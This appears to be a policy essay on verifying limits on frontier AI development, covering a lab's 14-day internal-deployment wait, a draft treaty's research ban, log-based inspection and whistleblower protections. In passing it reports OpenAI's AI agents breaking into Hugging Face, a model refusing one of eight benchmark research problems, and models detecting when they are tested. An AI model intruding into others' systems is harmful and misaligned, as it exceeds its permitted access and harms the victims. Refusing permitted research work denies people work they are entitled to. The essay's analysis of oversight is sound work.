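### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic made a promise in November 2026 that is a good test case because it works much like a temporary ban. Amodei had proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days, at least at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days "as an experiment". The promise, which Häggström (2026) reproduces in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and rules out using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models.

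No treaty requires this, so Anthropic could change its mind without breaking any agreement between states. But if a treaty used the same words, inspectors would have to decide which uses they covered. For example, employees might use the new model for four different jobs on the fifth day after its training ends.

| Use on day 5 | Would it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in the billing system | No |
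| Checking whether the new model deceives its users | No, as long as the purpose is safety |
| Speeding up the code that will train the next model | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Writing a filter for the next model's training data | Unclear |

The filter is hard to classify. Better data can make a model more capable, but Amodei lists code for filtering data among the "mundane and unremarkable" things AI companies have done with their models for years. The proposal is meant to distinguish such work from AI that builds its own successor without human help, but a ban on capability research could cover both.

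The starting date is also unclear. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic said Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If the 14 days begin when training ends, researchers could use an unfinished version the week before without breaking the promise as written. Allowing this but forbidding the same work once the model was finished would make little sense.

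A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a more exact rule. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and no one could use that checkpoint for anything besides safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and later rise to 90. The developer could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime, and could use it in an emergency if the auditor approved it for a specific incident. This rule would settle both difficult questions, since it covers unfinished versions and forbids even routine uses such as fixing the billing system. But it would burden the company more, because its staff could not use the new model even for harmless work during the wait.

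#### Who would know?

The researcher who used the model too early and anyone who managed access to it would be the first to know about a breach. Colleagues might not notice. During the waiting period, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Someone who switched to the new model might be doing the same job in the same program, a little faster.

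A regulator that received quarterly summaries would probably learn nothing until long after the 14 days were over. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to host would have a better chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes them as embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. To check the 14-day promise, evaluators would need records of who used which model and permission to report what they found.

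The company might not gain much from breaking such a short wait once. Gould and Bostock estimate that observing the wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a median delay of about two weeks in reaching AI that can fully automate AI research, and about four weeks in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates come from models by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A 60-day wait would cause a longer delay, estimated at 126 days, so the company would be more tempted to break it. But a breach that lasted 60 days would leave more records and give more people time to notice it.

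#### What record would settle it?

An investigator would have to establish when training ended, which model answered a particular request and what the request was for. A hash filed with an outside auditor on the day training ended would fix the date and identify the weights. The company's servers could attach the same hash to every answer the model gave, along with the time and the name of the requesting team. If the log showed that the new model had rewritten part of the next model's training code on day 9, the banned use would be hard to dispute.

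A clean log would be less convincing, because the company could have recorded the new model's answers under an older model's name. Inspectors could test for this by re-running a random sample of requests on the model named in the log. Where exact reproduction is possible, a long answer from a different model would almost certainly fail to match. Suppose the ten engineers' 600 million tokens were hidden among the 90 billion that the company attributed to staff using approved models. One token in 150 would then come from the banned model, and re-running 450 randomly chosen passages of equal length would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its passages. Inspectors could do this without reading any customer's conversations.

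The sample could only include answers that the company had recorded, so the inspectors would also need evidence that the log was complete. The token count could provide some, but the ten engineers' work would come to 600 million tokens a day, and leaving all of it out of the log would change the total by far less than its margin of error.

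## Can a ban on capability research be enforced inside a lab?

A ban on capability research would cover new training methods, new model designs and the small experiments that show which of them work, even if the developer never built a large model from the results. An experiment that leads to a more capable AI model can take less computation than ten engineers use in a day of working with a banned model.

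### What the MIRI draft forbids

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute they need;
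- ways of training a model across scattered sites outside monitored data centres, or of getting around the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Most of an AI developer's own research would come under the rule on training methods. An international office would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and it could revise those decisions as the field changed. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. If a company's engineers happened to discover a better way to train any model, they could report it through a secure channel that each government would have to provide.

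To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and station auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI labs. Inspectors would also confirm that training runs large enough to need approval used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. A council led by the United States and China could order an inspection if there were credible signs of a breach, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. The council would decide by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own companies.

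### Five seconds of computation

Useful research can be far too small for a compute threshold to catch. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute, because they did the same calculation more efficiently and could be shown to work without training a whole model.

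The best-known example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors' published experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the MIRI draft's approval threshold. The 20,000 chips in the earlier training example could do that much arithmetic in five seconds.

These figures leave out failed attempts and the later work of testing an idea in larger models, so the real totals were higher. The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training altogether. Research would then be easier to detect, though Barnett expects researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute.

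Capability research may produce a better training method that is only a few lines of code, which an engineer can remember and retype on another machine.

### Where research compute goes

A verifier that watched only final training runs would miss most of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had published their accounts before listing on the stock market.

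| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models the companies never released and other research. The table measures money, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

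At OpenAI's ratio, the declared run of 6.7 million chip-hours in the earlier example would come with about 63 million chip-hours of other research and development. Three hundred forbidden experiments of 40 chip-hours each would add 12,000 chip-hours, or 0.02 per cent of that, which no meter could detect. The more research a treaty allows, the easier it is to hide forbidden experiments among the permitted ones. A broad ban would make the verifier's job easier, because most of the 63 million chip-hours would no longer have a lawful purpose, and a company that kept using them would have to explain why.

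### Better experiments, lower thresholds

AI is also reducing the number of experiments needed for a discovery. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems, ranging from choosing training data to making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI model, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions. The researchers used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

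Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a full 40-hour attempt takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/170 of the amount that would need approval. At 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, a result that took the expert 40 hours would take about 17 hours. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, a cap on research compute would have to fall 16-fold to hold research to the same pace.

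That projection is probably too steep for real research. The problems in *TasteVal* fit on one chip and can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results has been doubling only about every 15 months. An AI reviewer also found no method with a genuinely new component in 540 submissions by the models. But the MIRI draft would still forbid a new combination of old methods if it dramatically reduced the compute needed for training.

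Some research may become undetectable to monitoring instruments. An AI model's reasoning did not count towards the 40 hours, and an earlier model, Opus 5.0, used its experiments more efficiently when it could reason for longer. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. In a test on 1,173 past experiments, the best model had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. A developer that can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Its chips would then only be running a model, and that is all a current probe would report.

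A verifier could respond by monitoring what the models are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests automatically screening prompts, outputs and the tools that models use. People would object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. However, users or models might disguise the work, and the screening would have to cover nearly every chip able to run a capable model.

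### An overnight experiment

Suppose a verifier finds an experiment in which a team is trying to teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. The team prepares twelve sets of worked solutions, each teaching this slightly differently, and fine-tunes a model with 1 billion parameters on each set. If every set contains 2 billion tokens, the usual formula gives a total of 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 100 chip-hours. One server with eight chips could finish the job overnight and stay far below the approval limit.

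The team calls this safety research because the model should make fewer false statements. The same work could also be efficiency research, if the model reached correct answers in fewer tokens, and capability research, if it became better at mathematics and programming.

The draft treaty gives more weight to the effect of the work than to its motive. It restricts methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities", so a sincere safety team could breach the treaty by accident. But a test on a small model may not show what the method would do in a large one. Inspectors would therefore want to know what the team planned to do next, and whether it had found the method by accident or had looked for it deliberately and was hiding that.

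| Evidence | Points to safety | Points to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success, chosen beforehand | Rate of false statements | Mathematics and coding scores, or compute saved |
| Models tested | The one customers use, or a small copy | A series of increasing sizes, to predict the effect on a much larger model |
| Where the code went | An update to the current model | The training program for the next general model |

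None of this is conclusive alone, because a careful safety team would also check that mathematics scores had not fallen and might test several model sizes to make sure the method was reliable.

The team's choice after seeing the results would be better evidence. Suppose version 4 halves the number of false statements and leaves mathematics unchanged, while version 9 removes only a tenth of them but makes the model much better at mathematics. The team's account is credible if it adopts version 4 and stops there, but hard to believe if it passes version 9 to the people preparing the next model. Even if the team adopts version 4, a different team could find version 9 in the company's files a year later and use it.

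Reviewers judging the plan in advance would have much less evidence. Scher considers the later effects of research inherently difficult to predict, and in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, the speaker acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. AI reviewers might not help much yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77 per cent, on pairs selected because people felt strongly about them. Judging a proposal's purpose is a different task from judging its merit, but I would not expect it to be easier when the applicant has a reason to mislead.

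### Traces in the company's records

Project approvals would leave the earliest record. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the verifier before starting. This would mostly prevent accidental breaches, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. If the team registered the overnight experiment as a plan to reduce false statements, then chose the version that was best at mathematics, its choice would not match the plan on file. If the team never registered the experiment, it would struggle to claim that it had misunderstood the rules.

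Code histories show who changed a program and when, so inspectors could trace version 9 into the next model's training program. An AI reviewer, like the one proposed for secret training data, could scan all of a company's code and report only suspected breaches. But neither the reviewer nor a signed ledger of the code would reveal a program that the company had withheld from the start.

Experiment logs record which code ran on which chips. Research by AI agents may leave fuller logs than research by people, because agents work from written instructions and write reports, but it leaves fewer human witnesses. If the company left the overnight experiment out of its logs, compute accounting would be too imprecise to reveal the missing 100 chip-hours.

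Hiring is a weak signal of this breach. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the MIRI draft would track the careers of people who had worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. A secret government project would have to recruit from this group, and someone might notice. A leading developer already employs such researchers and can move twenty of them to another project without advertising a job.

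A later model may perform better than its declared training can explain. If a model reportedly trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matched older ones that needed three times as much, its developer might have found a better method, improved its data or understated the compute it used, and test scores would not show which. Scher regards such a jump only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

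Inspectors would probably have the best chance of catching hidden research when the developer tries to use it. A method for improving large models is of little use until someone trains a large model with it, and under the draft, inspectors would review the code for that run. The developer would have to disguise the method or do without it. This check would miss improvements to fine-tuning below the approval limit and to running finished models.

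### Does a compute cap need a research ban?

Supporters of a ban on capability research argue that a cap on training compute would not last without it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a compute limit.

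Governments could instead keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that this could end with surveillance of home computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it worked.

Some evidence suggests that a compute cap would itself slow research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer. In their experiments, an older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Their largest models had only 29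 million parameters, so their conclusions about large models depend on a long extrapolation.

If they are right, developers confined to small training runs would get much less out of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers under a lasting compute limit would shift to looking for ways to make better use of small runs, as some academic labs do now. Epoch AI similarly thinks companies short of compute have more reason to gamble on methods that save it, though testing whether a method works at scale still takes a lot of chips.

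This makes a narrower ban attractive. A treaty could allow small experiments but restrict large-scale tests of new methods and the use of those methods in large training runs. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of detecting both. The ban would miss some useful discoveries, including many like those in Barnett's catalogue, but enforcing it would not require inspectors to detect an overnight job on eight chips.

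Scher argues that a broad ban could work without catching everyone, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He informally guesses that effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. The ban would not deter a company whose leaders had already decided to cheat, but that company would lose access to the ideas that other researchers now publish.

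Scher and colleagues, who propose restricting research, admit that it could seriously harm science and liberty. They call it "controversial and normally a bad idea" and concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. Scher also warns of political repression and damage to legitimate research. American law has some uncomfortable precedents. Export rules held back private work on encryption until 1996. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this violates freedom of speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

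Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, since it could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Much of the intrusion is unnecessary for catching a developer acting alone. Tracking tens of thousands of researchers makes sense for finding a secret project in an unknown place, but here the verifier already knows the company and where its staff work. Inspecting the code and research records of a few large developers would affect far fewer people, and those records are the most likely to contain the evidence.

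## Would employees report their own employer?

A developer can leave a forbidden experiment out of its logs, but the people who ran it will still remember it. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can reach them. How well these methods work depends more on how many people know about a breach, and how willing they are to talk, than on how much compute it uses.

### How a treaty programme would work

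In most existing schemes, an employee who sees something wrong has to find the right office and contact it unprompted. Baker and colleagues would instead have employees meet the verifier routinely, so nobody has to make the first move. Take the developer that trained a model for 35 days and declared 14. The programme would run roughly like this:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on what staff may disclose. Employees may describe a suspected breach in general terms and say where to look, but they may not hand over weights, data or code.
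2. The developer names the employees whose work bears on its declarations. The verifier compares the list with publications and social media, and checks that people know what someone in their job should know.
3. These employees regularly visit a nearby office that the verifier guards. Online messages would be riskier, because the company might have cameras in the workplace or software on the employee's computer.
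4. Each employee reads the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, which it uses to confirm that the company made the same declaration elsewhere.
5. The employee tells the verifier whether the declaration is accurate. Every visit lasts equally long, so a long conversation cannot give an informant away.
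6. The verifier looks for independent evidence of anything the employee reports.

Showing employees the declaration matters because they may hold evidence of a breach without knowing it. For example, a technician who replaced failed chips in the fifth week of the run would have no reason to report the repair unless they knew the developer had declared that the run ended after two weeks.

A company could leave inconvenient people off the list or send impostors, but anyone it did send could reveal the deception. Regular visits would be impractical for a chip manufacturer with 100,000 employees, but are more realistic for a developer's research and data-centre staff. The agreed list of questions also protects the company, because its employees can tell it whether inspectors tried to learn trade secrets.

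If a company told only a few loyal people about the breach, though, all of them might read the false declaration and confirm it.

### What interviews add

An interview may reveal something an employee never meant to disclose. The verifier could ask six engineers separately when the long training run began, which servers failed and what they were working on in the fourth week. They might all have memorised the false dates but not rehearsed an answer about the servers. If each of ten accomplices had an independent 10 per cent chance of slipping up, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did.

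Honest employees can also contradict the company's records by mistake. If 5 per cent did so, 100 interviews at a law-abiding developer would almost certainly produce at least one contradiction. Inspectors should treat a contradiction as a reason to check the server logs, as they would an alarm from a current probe. A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more powerful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments might abuse it.

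### How many insiders does it take?

The formula for sampled training steps also works for people. If *n* insiders decide independently, and each has a chance *p* of reporting a breach within a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each insider's chance of reporting, *p*, is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one reports is about 10 per cent with 10 insiders, 50 per cent with 69, 63 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 300. For a group of ten to reach 95 per cent, each member would need a 26 per cent chance of reporting, which seems high for people the company has picked for their loyalty.

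The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *p* for AI companies. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues have managers and beliefs in common and often own stock in the company. Suppose the whole group is equally likely to be content, in which case each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, or uneasy, in which case each has a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but the results change.

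| Insiders | Independent decisions | Shared mood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
| 300 | 95% | 63% |

A shared mood makes little difference to a small group, which was unlikely to produce a report anyway. It reduces the reassuring figure for 300 people the most, because the workforce is contented half the time, and even 300 contented insiders have only a 26 per cent chance of producing a report.

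If 300 people work on a project but only 20 know enough to recognise the breach, *n* is 20 and the chance of a report falls to 18 per cent. Members of a larger group may each be less likely to report, because they can assume that somebody else will. If tripling the group cut each person's chance of reporting to a third, the extra people would not make a report more likely.

Employees' influence on one another can also help the verifier. One engineer who voices doubts may encourage others to do the same, and offering personal immunity to the first to report, as in cartel law, would give each of them a reason to go first.

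### The people each breach needs

Large training projects have involved many possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers credited on three models from 2023 and 2024: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. If each contributor independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach within a year, there would be a 94 per cent chance of at least one report even from the GPT-4 team.

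But most of those people would not have known enough to report a false total. Someone who tested the finished model's German, for example, would not have known how many tokens it was trained on. The people who would know include those who ordered the breach, did the work, hid it from the monitoring equipment or managed the chips. The ranges below are rough estimates for a company that tries to keep each group small.

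| Breach | Likely insiders | People | Chance of a report in a year, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported training | Training engineers, data-centre managers, whoever prepares the declaration, senior executives | 20–100 | 18–63% |
| Prohibited fine-tuning | A small technical team and the manager who approved it | 2–10 | 2–10% |
| Banned internal deployment | The model's users and whoever controls access to it | 10–500 | 10–99% |
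| Hidden capability research | A research team, its managers and anyone who uses the results | 5–30 | 5–26% |

The number of people involved varies most for internal deployment, because the company decides how many people benefit from the model. If it tells 500 engineers that the banned model is an approved one, they are not knowingly helping with the breach. Some of them might still notice the discrepancy when they read the declaration.

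Technical monitoring and human witnesses reinforce each other. Every extra monitoring device that a company has to get around may require another specialist who could disclose the breach.

AI makes a report less likely by reducing the number of people a project needs. At OpenAI, agents do 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. At that rate, if a day of each were equally valuable, a project that once needed 100 people would need 24, and the chance of a report would fall from 63 to 21 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect some people, such as executives, data-centre staff and those who supervise the AI, to remain even if AI takes over all the engineering. Most of them might not understand what the agents were researching.

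### What past whistleblowers had in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people report, using 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. In the ranges below, the lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes cases with missing information.

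| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they stood to receive a share of the money recovered. The figure for money is low partly because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them.

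A more serious limitation for a treaty is that the sample contains only people who reported successfully and became famous for it. Perhaps 87 per cent of the colleagues who stayed silent also had strong moral principles. The study therefore cannot supply a value for *p*. Its figure for anonymity is probably too low, because anonymous informants are less likely to become famous.

Half of the whistleblowers first told somebody inside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent eventually told somebody outside it. Reporting internally first would be dangerous at a developer whose leaders had ordered the breach, because it would warn them. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which can be soon enough to interrupt a fraud that lasts three years, the median length in the sample. A report on that timescale would usually come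 too late to stop a week of fine-tuning, but it could still lead to a penalty.

AI companies may employ an unusually large number of people with strong views about safety. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that employees would report a breach. Criticising a company's well-known plans is easier than exposing a secret, and a company planning a breach probably wouldn't involve the people who signed the letter.

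### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The case did not involve a treaty breach, but it is relevant because two of the three say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups, and a treaty would make such contact routine.

OpenAI had allowed two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its records after its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was their technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she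 had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers, includes her account that she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

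Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI did not describe the violations in detail. But the three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that could happen whichever account is true. If one dismissal halved every insider's chance of reporting, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report from a group of 100 would fall from 63 per cent to 39 per cent.

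A written agreement on what staff may tell a verifier would let employees who kept to it show that their conversations were permitted, and would give the company a clear rule to enforce against anyone who said more. An employer could still dismiss someone for talking to a verifier and cite a different reason.

### What the law protects now

#### California

California's SB 53 has the most specific protections for AI employees in the United States. The text of the law on FindLaw requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except for reports that accuse them.

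This arrangement works well for reporting a breach that a rogue team has hidden from its managers. It works poorly when the managers ordered the breach, because the channel belongs to the company and even an anonymous report about a secret project may reveal who wrote it.

SB 53 also protects reports to outside authorities, but the protection for reporting dangers is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who knew about a few hundred forbidden experiments would struggle to show that the experiments met that standard. Before the bill passed, legislators removed contractors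 from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

#### Federal law

As of August 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI employees who report their employers, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

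The Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its most important feature, because many of the risks that worry AI staff involve no illegal conduct. This protection would matter less under a treaty, because a hidden training run would be illegal once a country had written the treaty's limits into its own laws. Most American state whistleblower laws already protect employees who report illegal conduct, and the Act would also protect them if the limits were in federal law.

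The Act covers reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, but probably not to an international inspectorate. The federal law on trade secrets gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes in confidence to American officials or to a lawyer, but not to foreign inspectors. Unless both laws change, an engineer who told a treaty verifier about a secret training method might be liable for revealing it.

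Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, support the bill but find several other gaps:

- Outside evaluators would not be covered if they work for an organisation that tests the developer's models.
- An employer could threaten a foreign employee's immigration status.
- Courts might not compensate a dismissed employee for shares that had not yet vested.
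- Employees who went to the press would have no protection, even if every official channel had failed.

They also propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would have had to prove its reason if her objection counted as a protected report.

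#### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and lets them go straight to the authorities without first telling the company. If a whistleblower later suffers harm at work, the employer has to show that the harm had another cause. The AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that Act, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. But the directive covers only certain areas of EU law, so it would protect people who report treaty breaches only if the EU put the treaty's limits into law in one of those areas. It also does not require any country to pay rewards.

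### How large would a reward have to be?

American financial regulators give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker think an AI programme may need to pay a larger share, because its informants could lose exceptionally well-paid careers. They cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The results are mixed on whether money also weakens moral motives.

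The fines in current AI law are too small to fund rewards that would match what an employee could lose. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage. For a 30 per cent reward to match $2 million, the fine would have to be at least $6.7 million, before counting lost future salary.

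The reward has to stay below the fine, as with bounties for cartel members, so that nobody can profit from arranging a breach and reporting it. A reward set as a percentage of the fine pays nothing if the government never imposes one, so a treaty would need its own fund to reward people who expose a company that its government is shielding.

### False reports

A reward gives people a reason to invent violations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after the verifier has independently confirmed the report, which removes most of the profit from lying. This rule would not deter false reports from an employee with a grudge, or from a rival government that wanted inspectors inside a competitor's data centre.

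False reports may do little harm if the office can recognise them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 people received awards. Beri and Baker point out that the number of useless tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If false tips succeeded often enough, companies would expect fines whether or not they obeyed the rules, and so would have less reason to obey them.

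Sorting the tips takes staff, and critics say the Commission has too few. If the team has about 40 people, in the middle of the range that Beri and Baker cite, each would have to handle more than 600 tips a year. An AI office would supervise far fewer companies, but its staff would need to understand training logs well enough to tell a real breach from a misunderstanding. Beri and Baker also want the office to advise employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. That would be useful in capability research, where even the team may not know whether its work is allowed.

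### Anonymity in a group of ten

The routine visits Baker and colleagues describe would hide who had spoken to the verifier, but the company can still identify an informant from the information they gave. If only ten people knew about the fine-tuning and inspectors went straight to the right server, the company would have ten suspects. The verifier could protect the informant by searching several servers, or by waiting for a scheduled inspection if the evidence would survive that long.

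Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. All four received it at first, but two later lost it. When a breach involves few people, an informant has few others to share the responsibility of reporting and is easier to identify. Legal protection after exposure therefore matters more in such a case than a secure website.

### If the state would punish the informant

National whistleblower law is of little use when the government is shielding the developer. An employee risks prison as well as dismissal, and officials could describe the report as espionage.

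Baker and colleagues' scheme includes in-person visits partly for this situation. The state has agreed to the visits in the treaty, so taking part is not suspicious, and cancelling them would be a warning sign. The verifier could employ interviewers from third countries, whom both sides might trust more than each other's officials. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering informants asylum, and Beri and Baker recommend S visas, which the United States grants to foreigners who help with criminal investigations.

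Asylum is a weak promise to someone whose parents and children would stay behind. It also helps only people who can leave the country. An employee arrested on leaving the verifier's office would not benefit, so the treaty would have to let informants remain under the verifier's protection until they could travel. States might accept that for a handful of named scientists, but probably not for thousands of employees.

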